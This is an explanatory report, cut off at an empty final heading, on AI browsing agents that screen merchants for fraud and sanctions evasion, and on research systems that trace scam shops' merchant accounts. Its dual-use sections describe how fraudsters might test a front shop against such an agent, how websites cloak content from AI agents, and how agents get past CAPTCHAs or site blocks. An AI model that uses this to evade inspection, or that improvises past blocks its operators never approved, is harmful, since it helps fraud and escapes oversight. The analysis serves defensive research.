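# Dual Use of Web-Browsing AI Agents That Screen for Fraud and Sanctions Evasion

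## Screening for illicit merchants and sanctions evasion, and what dual use means

Banks, payment companies and exporters screen customers, merchants, payments and shipments for signs of fraud or sanctions breaches. Much of this work consists of reading websites. For example, when an online handbag shop applies to take card payments, the acquirer (the bank or payment company that enables merchants to take cards) must establish whether the shop sells what it claims to sell, who owns it and where its goods go. The applicant provides these answers on the application form, so someone has to check them by looking through the shop's pages, finding the company in a business register, following a parcel on a courier's tracking page and perhaps looking up a customs declaration.

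Human analysts have done most of this screening. Payment companies and researchers are now building AI agents that can do it in a browser. An agent that is good at finding problems with a shop may also be useful to people other than the acquirer. A fraudster, for example, might use one to find shops with weak defences or to learn whether a front business would pass the acquirer's check.

### Who has to check, and what the card networks require

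The card networks, Visa and Mastercard, set rules for acquirers and hold each acquirer responsible for the merchants it brings in. The *Visa Acceptance Risk Standards* (Visa, 2024) require the acquirer to verify the applicant's name, address, phone number and business registration, obtain identity details for its directors, record how much of the company each principal owns, and compare the merchant with the applicable sanctions lists. The industry calls the core of this know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which means verifying who a customer is before serving them. For an online shop, the acquirer must also collect the web addresses where the shop advertises, sells and takes payment, and confirm that the merchant is their registered owner. It must review the goods, delivery methods and returns policy, and detect template-built websites with no real traffic.

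An approved shop receives a merchant ID, which links each card payment to the merchant account that receives it, and a category code for its line of business. Shops in high-risk lines of business must pass extra checks.

Visa's mandatory list covers only one aspect of ownership, the shares that the principals hold. Visa recommends, but does not require, web crawling, searches for negative news, and research into the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company regardless of whose name is on the papers. National law often requires more, but under Visa's own rules some of the most laborious web research is optional.

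Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets similar duties. An acquirer that breaks the screening rules and does not correct the fault within 30 days may have to pay up to $100,000 for each further 30-day period, with a maximum of $500,000 in twelve months. After approving an online merchant, the acquirer must keep reviewing the merchant's website, and must repeat the whole entry check if the merchant changes its owner, country or activities.

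The time allowed for this work has recently shrunk. Hyman (2026), in *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts*, announced for Mastercard that from July 2026 acquirers would have to open an investigation within 72 hours once signs of a scam pass a set threshold, and cut the merchant off if they confirm it. The trade publication Payments Dive reported the start of the rule that month. Visa's own programme, by its account, uses fines and fee discounts and lets the acquirer decide whether to investigate. Checkout.com, a payment company that must apply the Mastercard rule, explains in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* that someone usually reads the merchant's website for misleading claims, reviews its recent transactions and asks it for documents, and that the company must reach a preliminary verdict within the same 72 hours. *The burden is shifting. Do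 we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, a blog post by the vendor Cartis Payments, adds that every new merchant must pass a website scan before its first payment, but this is uncertain because Checkout.com's notice doesn't mention a scan. Even without that requirement, three days is a short time for a company with thousands of merchants, which makes software that can read websites appealing.

Other companies screen too. A payment facilitator, which signs up many small sellers under one acquirer, checks those sellers, but the acquirer is responsible for the result. Mastercard's *Stopping scam sites* (2025) advises acquirers to make sure that facilitators crawl their sellers' websites, limit each seller to about three active web addresses and give each one its own merchant ID. Online marketplaces vet the businesses that sell through them. Banks check their account holders and the payments that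 pass through the accounts, and the bank that issued a shopper's card is often the first to hear that a parcel never came. Exporters need to know whether the buyer on the order form is the one who will end up with the goods. That responsibility comes more from sanctions law and export controls than from card-network rules.

### What the checks are meant to find

A fraudulent shop takes money for goods that do not exist or are not what the page shows. Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) cites a Guardian investigation into a network of fake designer shops, reportedly run from China, that deceived more than 800,000 people in Europe and the United States. The sites offered heavy discounts, then stole the shoppers' card details or failed to send the real product. This kind of fraud is hard for the shopper's bank to detect, because the shopper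 authorised the payment and nothing looks wrong until the goods fail to arrive. By then the shop may have closed.

Transaction laundering means running payments for a hidden or prohibited business through the account of an approved merchant. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering Detection* (2025), a brochure from a company that investigates merchants, gives the example of a handbag shop whose website had stock photographs, odd product descriptions and inconsistent prices. Analysts found that the shop was a front and that its account was taking payments for illicit prescription sleeping pills. The mechanism is ordinary, though a brochure will naturally pick a neat case. A simpler deception is to apply under the wrong line of business. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) describes gambling companies doing this in places where online gambling is illegal.

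The two offences overlap, since many fraudulent shops launder their payments. *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, explains how. Merchant accounts are costly for a scam operator to acquire, while websites are cheap, so the operator gives the acquirer one web address and shows the victims another. An acquirer that inspects only the address on the application form will find a harmless shop, however carefully it looks. This seriously limits any screening method, human or automatic, that starts from what the applicant has declared.

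Sanctions evasion means hiding a sanctioned person, country or good from those required to block the deal. For example, a manufacturer under sanctions may need electronic components, so a recently founded trading company in a third country orders them. The company's only director has no visible tie to the manufacturer. The exporter checks the buyer's name against the sanctions list and finds no match. Any trace of the real customer is more likely to be in the company register, the shipping records or a customs declaration that does not fit the goods.

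### Evidence that a crawler does not reach

Companies have long had static crawlers, which download a web page's code and search it for words, links or images without pressing anything on the page. These work well for a shop that lists forbidden goods on its front page, but badly for most of the questions in the handbag shop's file. A company register shows nothing until someone types a name into the search box, and a courier's site requires a tracking number. The name of the firm that processes a shop's payments may appear only after a visitor has put a bag in the basket and gone to the checkout. In *RISK*, a paper from the payments company Ant International, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) say they built something else because the useful facts often lie on pages that load only after a series of actions, which static crawlers cannot carry out.

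Programmers can write a script that does the clicking. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of some 11,000 shopping sites, used a "checkout crawler" that picked product options, pressed the most likely "Add to cart" button, opened the cart and went on to the checkout. Automating this single path through one type of site took considerable engineering. Such a script would not work on a customs portal, and it could not change course to investigate a strange returns address.

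Some sites also resist inspection. They may put up a verification barrier, such as a CAPTCHA, to stop automated visitors while letting people through, or they may show a suspected inspector something innocent. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 71 suspected phishing sites that were still live when tested, 18 refused a standard automated script but worked normally for a human visitor. Phishing sites are built to steal passwords and other data, and the share among fake shops may well be different. But the operator of a fake shop has the same reason to turn inspectors away, and an acquirer whose crawler receives an error message could easily conclude that the site is dead.

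The older ways to check a merchant are to buy something from it or visit it. A test purchase is good evidence because the card statement shows which merchant account took the money, and an investigator can compare that with the account the shop should be using. It also costs money and takes an analyst's time for every shop.

A browsing agent falls between the crawler and the analyst. It is a language model that operates a web browser by repeatedly reading a page, choosing an action such as a click, and reading the result. Nobody has to program its path in advance. The agent receives its task in ordinary language, often with a standard operating procedure (SOP), the written steps an investigator or agent follows for one type of check. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,513 such tasks from Ant's working systems, where agents already carry them out. The tasks fall into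 eight groups and closely match the handbag shop's file. Some concern the product, the merchant's registration and licences, or the customer. Others have the agent follow a shipment, look up a customs clearance, or check whether a website belongs to the company that claims it, has consistent contents and has a legitimate payment page. The earlier *RISK* paper also lists a search for transaction laundering, and mentions that an anomaly in a customs record may point to sanctions evasion, among other things.

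### Dual use

A tool or finding is dual use if it serves both a protective and a harmful purpose. In trade law, the term refers more narrowly to goods with both civilian and military uses, which sanctions evaders often trade in. Here it refers to the screening agents and to what people learn by building and running them.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) provides a clear example of dual use from a related area. The paper presents an instrument for measuring how often websites serve AI agents different content from what other visitors get, a practice known as cloaking. The paper acknowledges that a site operator who cloaks could use the same instrument to adjust the site until the instrument no longer detected anything. The operator would not need to modify the instrument, because auditors and cloakers both want to know whether the cloaking is detectable.

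Screening agents are dual use in this sense, but the label is not very informative because it also applies to telephones. Splitting the claim into separate questions makes it testable and helps show what a safeguard covers, since a safeguard can address one question without addressing the others. For example, an acquirer that restricts access to its screening agent does not stop a stranger from giving a similar task to a general-purpose agent.

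An agent that can work through a checkout to see who processes the payments could do the same for someone looking for shops with poor fraud controls. A patient thief could also do this by hand, or with a script like the one from 2019, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what an abuser could already do without it. That risk may vary by ability. Comparing a customs declaration with a product page has no obvious use for someone testing stolen card numbers, but getting past a verification barrier could be useful to nearly anyone.

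An abuser can misuse a screening agent by running it on their own front business and reading the verdict before the acquirer does, which doesn't require the agent's skills to carry over to a new task. How easy this is depends on who can run the agent. People use a hosted model through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut it off, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Chen and colleagues trained their *RISK* agent from a small open-weight model and published their code, so a screening agent outside any acquirer's control is a possibility worth taking seriously.

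The information that the tool holds or reveals could help an evader. An SOP lists what an agent should look at and in what order, and a written verdict may reveal which detail gave a shop away. Some information of this kind is already public for good reasons. In its notice on the 2026 Mastercard rules, Checkout.com lists the events that trigger an investigation, with the percentages, and urges payment facilitators to teach them to their merchants. An honest shop with a generous returns policy needs to know that a high refund rate can bring an investigator to its website, but the operator of a fake shop can read the same notice.

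## How a merchant-risk browsing agent works

Ant International's two papers describe such agents in detail. RISK, from September 2025, explains how Chen and colleagues trained their small model. RiskWebWorld, from April 2026, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agents in the two papers have nearly the same design, and little of it is specific to merchants.

### One step of the loop

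A language model takes in text and images and returns only text, so it needs a program to operate the browser. Ant used an existing open-source framework for this. The program sends the model a description of each page and carries out the action the model returns, until the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit.

Suppose the agent is looking for the handbag shop's owner and has just opened the search page of a company register. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a history of the steps so far, and the task. It also sends a screenshot of the page and an outline of the page's underlying structure, in which every button, link and text box has a number.

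The model's reply has a fixed format: free-form reasoning, one sentence on whether its last action worked, a memory of one to three sentences, its next goal, and one or more actions. Here it might write that the register opened correctly, record the company name from the application form, set the goal of searching for that name, and list two actions, typing the name into box 12 and clicking button 13. The program carries them out, and the next step begins with the list of results. If the page changes before the program has finished a series of actions, the program drops the rest and shows the model the new page.

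The memory matters because the model has access to a page's full content only while the browser is on it, and afterwards relies on its notes. Chen and colleagues found that in long tasks their small model sometimes misremembered the results of earlier steps. This is a serious fault in merchant screening, where much of the work is comparing details across sites.

Chen and colleagues count 13 types of action in RISK, though their tables define 15. The agent can search Google, go to a web address, go back, refresh the page and switch tabs. On a page it can click, type, press special keys, choose from a drop-down menu, scroll, and jump to specific text. It can also wait for a page to load, read a saved file, and extract the answer to a question (such as what the returns address is) from the page's text. The remaining action ends the task and submits the result.

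All of these actions are general web-browsing actions, and someone booking a train ticket uses most of them. The agents in RiskWebWorld have 19 actions, and the new ones are just as general: closing a tab, taking a screenshot, listing a menu's options, running code in the page, and attempting a CAPTCHA that requires dragging a slider. Only the task it receives and, in RISK's case, its training examples make this a screening agent.

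### A published task: where is the ship going?

Chen and colleagues print one RiskWebWorld task in full. The agent has to find out where a ship has come from and where it is heading, which helps an investigator judge whether the shipment on an invoice really took place. The task text first assigns the model a role, as an ocean-freight specialist who also cleans data and automates web work. The SOP then sets out five steps, which in paraphrase are:

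1. Extract the ship's name from a line of text. Such a line may run the name together with a voyage code, as in "Ocean Star 2 V015E" (an invented example). The agent must drop the voyage code but keep the 2, because numbers, carrier prefixes and trailing letters can belong to the name.
2. Open the ship-tracking site MarineTraffic, or VesselFinder if MarineTraffic is unavailable, and type the name into the search box.
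3. Open the most relevant match. If there is none, cut off anything else that looks like part of a voyage code and search once more. If that fails too, report failure and stop.
4. On the ship's page, copy the location under "Last Port" as the origin and the location under "Destination" as the destination. If either is missing, leave it empty.
5. Hand in the answer.

The answer has only three fields: the origin, the destination, and whether the search succeeded. A second language model then judges whether the answer is correct.

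The agent fetches two place names, but a person or another program has to compare them with the paperwork to judge whether the shipment is suspicious. Other tasks in the benchmark leave more of the judgement to the agent, such as deciding whether a shop's payment page is legitimate.

Most of the expertise in the ship task is in the SOP, which specifies which site to try first, which parts of a name to keep and when to give up. Chen and colleagues also made a version without the SOP, in which the agent is told only to extract the name and find the two places. Agents generally needed more steps for tasks without an SOP, so the SOP saves effort, but a capable model can attempt the task without it.

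### Training a small model to do it

Chen and colleagues cite speed and price as their reasons for training their own model instead of renting a leading commercial one. A typical ten-step task often took more than 200 seconds with a commercial model, and theirs reduced this to under 60. Price mattered because risk management at this scale can require millions of model calls a day.

The agent is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads both text and images. The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is small by current standards. Without further training, it succeeded in only 0.6% of the multi-step tasks in a test set of recorded web sessions.

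In the first, supervised stage of training, the model learned to imitate correct examples. Chen and colleagues had collected 8,492 single steps, each pairing a page with the right action, and 2,386 longer runs averaging about seven steps. One pass through these examples raised the score on recorded multi-step tasks from 0.6% to 75.3%.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a formula rewards the model's good attempts. At each training step, the model wrote eight different replies. The algorithm is called group-relative because it made replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of the eight replies choose the right action, for example, the model becomes more likely to choose that action. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that step.

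The formula for the reward R is:

R = α · (format) + β · θ · (stepwise accuracy)

The format term rewards a reply that the program can read, and the accuracy term rewards a reply with the correct action. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.9, because the supervised stage had already taught the model most of the format. The factor θ gives more weight to the later steps of a task. For step i of a task with n steps, it is:

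θ(i) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−(2δ(i − 1)/(n − 1) − δ)))

With γ = 0.7 and δ = 4, θ follows an S-shaped curve. In a seven-step task, θ is about 0.71 for the first step, 0.85 for the fourth and 0.99 for the last. A correct, readable reply therefore earns about 0.73 at the start and nearly 1 at the end. The reasoning is that early steps are much alike across tasks, while later ones differ more and decide whether the agent finds the answer.

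It's unclear how much θ contributes. Chen and colleagues report worse results when they gave the early steps much less weight or made the curve much steeper. But all eight replies in a group concern the same step and so share the same θ, and the usual version of this algorithm divides each group's rewards by their spread. If all the replies are readable, that division cancels θ almost entirely.

During the first of six passes through the training data, the team gave partial credit for partly correct actions, which helped the model improve quickly. After that, they gave credit only for fully correct actions, because a model that keeps getting partial credit can get stuck producing partly correct actions. They also gave difficult steps up to 1.2 times the weight of easy ones, judging difficulty by how often a stronger model got the step right.

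The reinforcement stage trained the model only on single steps, because longer runs did not fit into the memory of the eight processors. The model was therefore trained to pick a good next action, but not directly trained to recover when a long task went wrong. This stage raised its score on recorded multi-step tasks from 75.3% to 82.8%.

Live websites are harder because pages change and the agent encounters layouts it has never seen. The finished model completed 70.5% of tasks on them, compared with 67.0% after the supervised stage alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model ten times its size, completed 68.9%. The lead is narrow, but the more important result is that a 7-billion-parameter model reached that level. The finished model also improved on general web tasks unrelated to risk.

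The 70.5% success rate, however, may count only the tasks that the agent completed. Chen and colleagues report that their agent completed 87.6% of tasks. Two weaker models have success rates far above their completion rates (46.4% against 8.3% in one case), which makes little sense if the success rate counts all tasks. If it counts only completed tasks, the trained agent got about 62% of all tasks right, and the larger Qwen model about 61%.

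### How general models score on real screening tasks

Chen and colleagues gave the 1,513 RiskWebWorld tasks to existing models without further training. Each agent had its own isolated browser and at most 20 steps, and the run ended early after three failed actions in a row. Answers that were numbers or other exact values had to match exactly, and a language model judged the free-text answers.

The table gives the three best models' success rates in per cent. Google's Gemini-3-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 are hosted models, and Qwen3-VL-235B is open-weight.

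| Type of task | What the agent looks for | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs audit | Declaration and clearance status | 69.8 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| Website identity | Whether a site works and belongs to the stated company | 60.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Logistics tracking | Progress of a shipment or ship | 56.6 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Client profile | Public contact and identity details | 53.5 | 54.7 | 54.3 |
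| Content consistency | Contradictions in a site's brand, product and company details | 50.9 | 54.6 | 51.8 |
| Product profile | Legal restrictions, customs codes, odd prices | 39.2 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Payment channel | Who processes payments, and whether the page is legitimate | 39.1 | 32.2 | 36.8 |
| Merchant profile | Registration, licences, owners | 38.7 | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| All tasks | | 49.1 | 48.7 | 47.1 |

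The agents did best on customs audits because the task specifies the website and the route through it is predictable. To check a payment channel or a merchant's background, an agent has to explore several unfamiliar sites and combine what it finds. These tasks are also the most closely related to transaction laundering and hidden ownership, so the agents did worst on some of the checks that an acquirer would most like to automate.

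The open-weight model, which people can run unsupervised, finished only two points behind the best hosted one.

Two agents with the same success rate could also differ greatly in how safe they are for an acquirer to use. The standing instructions require the model to mark a task as unsuccessful if any part of the answer is missing or uncertain. The benchmark counts this as a failure, just as it does when an agent wrongly approves a payment page. The first takes some of an analyst's time, but the second may lead the acquirer to accept a fraudulent shop.

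Models that specialise in operating screens did surprisingly badly, and several scored zero. They often wrote down a sensible next goal but then took an invalid action, such as clicking on an element that did not exist or trying to solve a CAPTCHA when there was none on the page. After an error message, they tended to repeat the mistake. The one specialist that did fairly well, BU-30B, was trained on data in the same framework and format that the benchmark uses. When Chen and colleagues shortened the standing instructions, its score fell from 32.4% to 15.9%, while the general model Kimi-K2.5 fell only from 32.6% to 32.1%. The other specialists may therefore have scored low partly because the format was unfamiliar.

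Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small Qwen3-VL-8B model on 640 more tasks from Ant's systems, which raised its score from 20.2% to 36.4%, above untrained models about four times its size. Unlike RISK, this training rewarded entire runs on live websites. A correct final answer earned 1 point, a reasonable attempt with a wrong answer earned 0.3, and a run that only finished in time earned 0.1. Longer runs earned slightly less, so an agent that took twice as many steps as the quickest one in its group kept 95% of the reward for its result. Each action also added 0.02 if it was correctly formatted and subtracted 0.02 if it wasn't.

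### Verification barriers and other obstacles

Some websites in RiskWebWorld put up a verification barrier before they show the information. On others, a cookie notice or a request to choose a region covers the page, and the agent has to deal with it first. Pages may also load slowly or redirect the browser, which can make the agent act on something that is no longer there. Chen and colleagues included these obstacles on purpose because Ant's agents encounter them in daily work. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so an agent that cannot get past a CAPTCHA fails the task however well it reads registers or payment pages.

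The strongest models rarely failed at clicking or typing. One of their two typical weaknesses was finding another approach when the planned one failed. In a shipment-tracking task, Gemini-3-Pro detected that the main website had blocked it and correctly switched to the alternative site in its instructions. That site led to a missing page, but the model did not look for the information elsewhere, and the task failed.

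It is debatable how far this was the model's fault. The ship's SOP names two websites and tells the agent when to stop, and many compliance departments would want an agent to follow such an SOP exactly. An agent that improvises after a website blocks it will complete more tasks, but it may do things that neither its employer nor the website's owner has approved.

*AgentHeal* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of recovery. It simulates blocks on automated visitors, regional restrictions and server failures that last for the whole task, so reloading the page doesn't help and the agent has to find the same information in a mirror, a cache or an archive. Such a copy may be good enough for checking a ship's specifications, but it is often a poor substitute for a shop's current page, because an archived page may date from before the fraud began.

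Agents also respond differently to verification barriers. In tests reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), some agents could not get through and kept reloading the page, while some based on Anthropic's Claude models declined to solve the CAPTCHA, citing safety guidelines. A low score on a task with a barrier may therefore reflect refusal as well as lack of skill. Refusals could partly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's weaker result in RiskWebWorld (32.4% overall), but this is a guess.

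The strongest models also struggled to put evidence together. When Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, had to check a shop's payment channel, it found the right pages and noticed useful clues but still gave the wrong answer. The clues were scattered among many products, categories and payment details, and the model failed to separate them from the rest and draw the right conclusion.

Some failures on live websites are not caused by the agent. In *WebFovea* (2026), an agent attempted 100 tasks on live sites. Sixteen of the sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, and in 13 tasks the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition. Another six tasks had structural obstacles such as picture CAPTCHAs. RiskWebWorld can have similar errors. In the ship task, for example, the correct answer changes whenever the ship reaches a port. The models' true success rate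 may therefore have been somewhat higher than 49.1%, even when they were tested.

### Newer models

It is certainly higher now. The models in RiskWebWorld date from around the end of 2025, and later models score much higher on other tests of browser and computer use. In a June 2026 comparison by Stagehand, a vendor of browser-automation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also tested in RiskWebWorld, scored 59.5%. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored 90.6%, failing about three quarters less often.

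Other tests show similar results. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in August 2026 with 86.0%, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. R&D World (2026) lists developers' own figures for the same test, including 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so more than one model has made progress. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on live websites, the best agent listed by Steel, another vendor of browser tools, scored 97.0%.

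None of these tests covers merchant screening, and their scores do not carry over directly. Everyday web tasks mostly involve sites whose owners want visitors to succeed, whereas the operator of a fake shop does not want an inspector to. Still, a model that fails a quarter as often on ordinary browsing tasks should score much higher than 49.1% on RiskWebWorld, particularly on tasks that are difficult because the model must keep track of evidence.

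The first tests by Browser Use, the company behind the framework Ant's agents run on, provide some direct support for this. Claude Fable was better than earlier models at keeping track of a task's conditions and moving between sources, which is roughly what Qwen3.5-397B failed to do in the payment-channel task. Its remaining errors were ordinary for browser agents, which still click on the wrong result, overlook a condition or answer before they have enough proof. Verification barriers may still stop a more capable model, either because it refuses to pass them or because the site has blocked its network.

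Ant's reasons for training a small model also still hold, even though models have become more accurate. In Stagehand's comparison, Claude Fable 5 took almost nine minutes per task and cost 52 cents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, took under two minutes and cost about 3 cents, with an accuracy of 71.8%. At ten model calls per task, a million calls a day would cover 100,000 tasks. If screening tasks cost the same as Stagehand's, this would cost about $52,000 a day with Claude Fable 5 and $2,900 with Gemini 3 Flash. An acquirer with many merchants might therefore use a cheap model for routine checks and an expensive one for doubtful cases, while someone examining a single shop can afford the best model available.

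## Detecting scam shops and tracing their payment accounts

An acquirer that suspects a shop needs to know whether it is a scam and which merchant account collects its money. Researchers published systems for both tasks in 2025. ScamFerret and ScamNet judge a shop from its pages and public records, while ScamMagnifier goes through the checkout to find the account.

### Judging a shop from its pages and records

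*ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a system that takes a web address and returns a verdict, the type of scam and the reasons. A language model receives the address, nine common signs of a scam (such as very low prices or a company that does not seem to exist) and descriptions of nine tools. Much like a browsing agent, it then works in a loop, in which it writes down the information it needs, picks a tool, reads the result and decides whether it has enough evidence. It can make at most ten tool calls before it gives its verdict.

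Three of the tools open a page and extract its text and links. The others search the web, X and Reddit, and look up the domain's registration record (WHOIS), DNS records and security certificates. For the handbag shop, the model might read the front page, follow a link to the company's details, search for reviews of that company and find that the domain is three weeks old. It cannot click a button or fill a basket, so it never reaches the checkout.

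The test set consisted of 1,200 scam sites and 1,200 legitimate ones from April 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4, ScamFerret reached an accuracy of 0.972 on English-language sites of four types: shops, technical support, cryptocurrency and investment. On shops in English, German and Japanese, it reached 0.993. It did this without any training on scam sites, and each site took about 73 seconds and cost about 21 cents to check.

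Most of the improvement over a plain language model came from gathering evidence. When GPT-4 received only the web address and the front page, its accuracy was 0.833 on the four types of scam and 0.891 on shops in the three languages. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro benefited less from the tools because they seldom used them and mostly opened the page and read it.

GPT-4 raised 18 false alarms, 16 of them on cryptocurrency sites. Misleading signals included phrases such as "free shipping", bad reviews of legitimate companies, and the common practice of hiding the owner's name in the registration record. GPT-4 also missed 33 scams. In some of these cases, it found no complaints about the site and treated that as evidence that the site was legitimate.

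That mistake matters for an acquirer, because a new shop has no customers who could complain. The scam sites in the test came from public lists of reported scams, and the legitimate ones from a web directory and the review site Trustpilot, so the search tools could find other people's opinions of a site. User reviews appear in the reasons for 64% of GPT-4's verdicts. ScamFerret may do considerably worse on a shop that opened last week. *RiskChainBench* (2026), a later benchmark with 600 locally hosted sites, gives the agent no information about a domain's reputation and requires it to support its risk report with evidence from the site itself.

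*ScamNet* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by training it further on examples of one task. Each example contained a shop's address, the text of its main page, its outgoing links and its registration data. The model's skill comes from this training, and it works from a fixed set of data about each shop rather than gathering its own evidence.

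The fine-tuning had two rounds. In the first, the model learned to label 18,922 sites from 2018 to 2021 as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, it learned from 200 sites with written reasons for the label. GPT-4 had drafted these reasons from four hand-written examples, and the researchers had corrected them. The team then tested the model on 340 fraudulent and 1,923 legitimate shops from May and June 2024:

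| System | Scam shops detected | Legitimate shops wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond Phish, an older classifier | 22.35% | 7.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning | 84.55% | 26.05% |
| ScamNet | 95.59% | 0.57% |

The paper's main result, a rise in detection from 22.35% to 95.59%, is a comparison with Beyond Phish, a small neural network that relies on hand-picked features such as the length of the web address. Fine-tuning the language model raised detection by only 11 percentage points. Its larger benefit was cutting false alarms from 26% of legitimate shops to about half a per cent.

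Beyond Phish had detected 90.10% of the scams in an older test set, so it performed much worse on newer ones, and its outdated training data probably explains much of the drop. When Nakano and colleagues trained the same classifier on 1,600 sites from their own data, it detected 81.5% of their English scam shops. But ScamNet was trained on the same old sites as the original Beyond Phish and still recognised scams from 2024, which is valuable because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

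The second round of fine-tuning used only 200 examples but raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are right, from 0.65 to 0.96. The team compared three training settings on the same test sites that produced the final result. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that choosing settings this way makes a system look better than it is. Still, the worst of the three settings reached 0.87, so this cannot account for most of the gain.

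ScamNet's explanations were less convincing than its classifications. Security experts reviewed its explanations for correctly classified sites, including 96 fraudulent shops. For those shops, every reason was relevant in only 20 explanations, and most reasons were relevant in the other 76. An analyst would need to check such an explanation before an acquirer closed a merchant's account.

Bitaab and colleagues concluded that general language models were not good enough at this task without fine-tuning, but ScamFerret's results suggest that giving a model better evidence can make up for the lack of it. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) found that general models handled unfamiliar scam messages better than a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The best general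 model scored only about 65%, though it had to choose between three answers ("scam", "clean" and "uncertain"). All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at recognising scam sites.

### Finding the account behind the checkout

Merchant accounts are much harder to obtain than websites, so scam operators use one account for many shops. *ScamMagnifier* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses these shared accounts to trace connections between shops.

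From May 2023 to June 2024, their system took a daily list of newly registered domains and waited 14 days for each site to be set up. It discarded sites that were not shops and ran Beyond Phish on the rest. For each shop that Beyond Phish flagged, a script operated a browser to put a product in the basket, fill in the forms with invented details and continue to the payment company's page. It recorded the merchant ID there and stopped without paying. The script navigated by keywords, like the checkout crawler from 2019, and used no language model.

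| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Shopping domains examined | 1,155,237 |
| Flagged as fraudulent | 46,746 |
| Successful checkouts | 41,863 |
| Merchant IDs found | 5,278 |
| Merchant IDs from one large payment company | 4,484 |
| Different merchant IDs at that company | 2,790 |

A checkout counted as successful if the script got through the shop's own pages, but only about one in eight successful checkouts revealed a merchant ID. The team examined 500 sites by hand to find out why the others had not. In 46% of cases, the shop took only cards and processed them on its own server, where a visitor cannot see which account receives the money. In another 29%, the script missed an ID that was there.

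A more flexible browsing agent could recover many of the missed IDs, but it would not help with the card-only shops. The IDs in the study came from online payment services, which include PayPal and Google Pay and display the IDs on the payment page. To identify the account behind an ordinary card payment, an investigator would still need to make a test purchase or get a bank's help.

If two shops show the same merchant ID, their customers' money goes to the same account. Bitaab and colleagues gave the merchant IDs they had collected to a large payment company, which they do not name. The company found 14,394 domains linked to those IDs in its records. Ten IDs accounted for 54.55% of the domains, and the most widely used was linked to 974. The company also linked some IDs to each other, for example because the same person had registered them or money had moved between their accounts. An investigator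 who starts with one fake handbag shop may therefore find hundreds of others, and the payment company can stop payments to all of them by closing one account.

The payment company knew an account's history, which the researchers did not, but it could not always tell where a shopper had come from. On 263 of the fraudulent sites, the checkout passed the shopper through a second domain, and the company saw only that domain. The researchers' script started at the shop, so it could record the whole route. The company has since begun to run ScamMagnifier internally.

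The team also built a browser extension that warns shoppers when a site uses a merchant ID from a known scam. Volunteers checked 497 sites with it, and experts judged 86 of them to be fraudulent. Beyond Phish alone detected 51 of these. Adding the merchant IDs raised the number to 66 without any additional false alarms. The extension missed the other 20 because their IDs had not appeared on a known scam site.

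Tracing is therefore most useful after someone has detected one of an operator's shops, and by then the operator may have earned a lot of money. About a fifth of the connected shops took their first payment within ten days of registering the domain, before ScamMagnifier would have visited them.

The effect of closing an account also depends on how many shops share it. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* (2025) describes 71 likely scam sites that shared twelve merchant accounts. Its *Purchase Scams* (2026) reports that the company tracked 1,800 merchant accounts across 2,500 scam sites in the first half of 2026. That is about 1.4 sites per account, compared with about five in ScamMagnifier. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies covered different payment methods and found their sites in different ways.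 But if operators are using more accounts, closing one stops fewer shops. Recorded Future also reports that operators move accounts between sites, so a shop may no longer use a merchant ID recorded a week earlier.

Bitaab and colleagues state that they visited only public websites, avoided excessive traffic, had no access to personal data and never completed a purchase. They conclude that they harmed no website or business. They reported the merchant IDs to the payment companies where possible, and the domains to Google and Microsoft. They also tried to alert Shopify, the platform used by 59% of the fraudulent shops, but could not reach the right department.

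The claim that no business suffered is plausible, though legitimate merchants were slightly affected. The team checked 1,000 flagged sites by hand and found that 23 were legitimate. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 46,746 flagged shops were legitimate, and the script may have left several abandoned baskets in each, which is a nuisance at worst. A mistaken entry in a list of fraudulent merchant IDs would do more damage, because it would trigger a warning on every shop that uses the account. The team does not discuss whether card thieves, who test stolen cards at checkouts, could use the same automation.

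### When the agent is the customer

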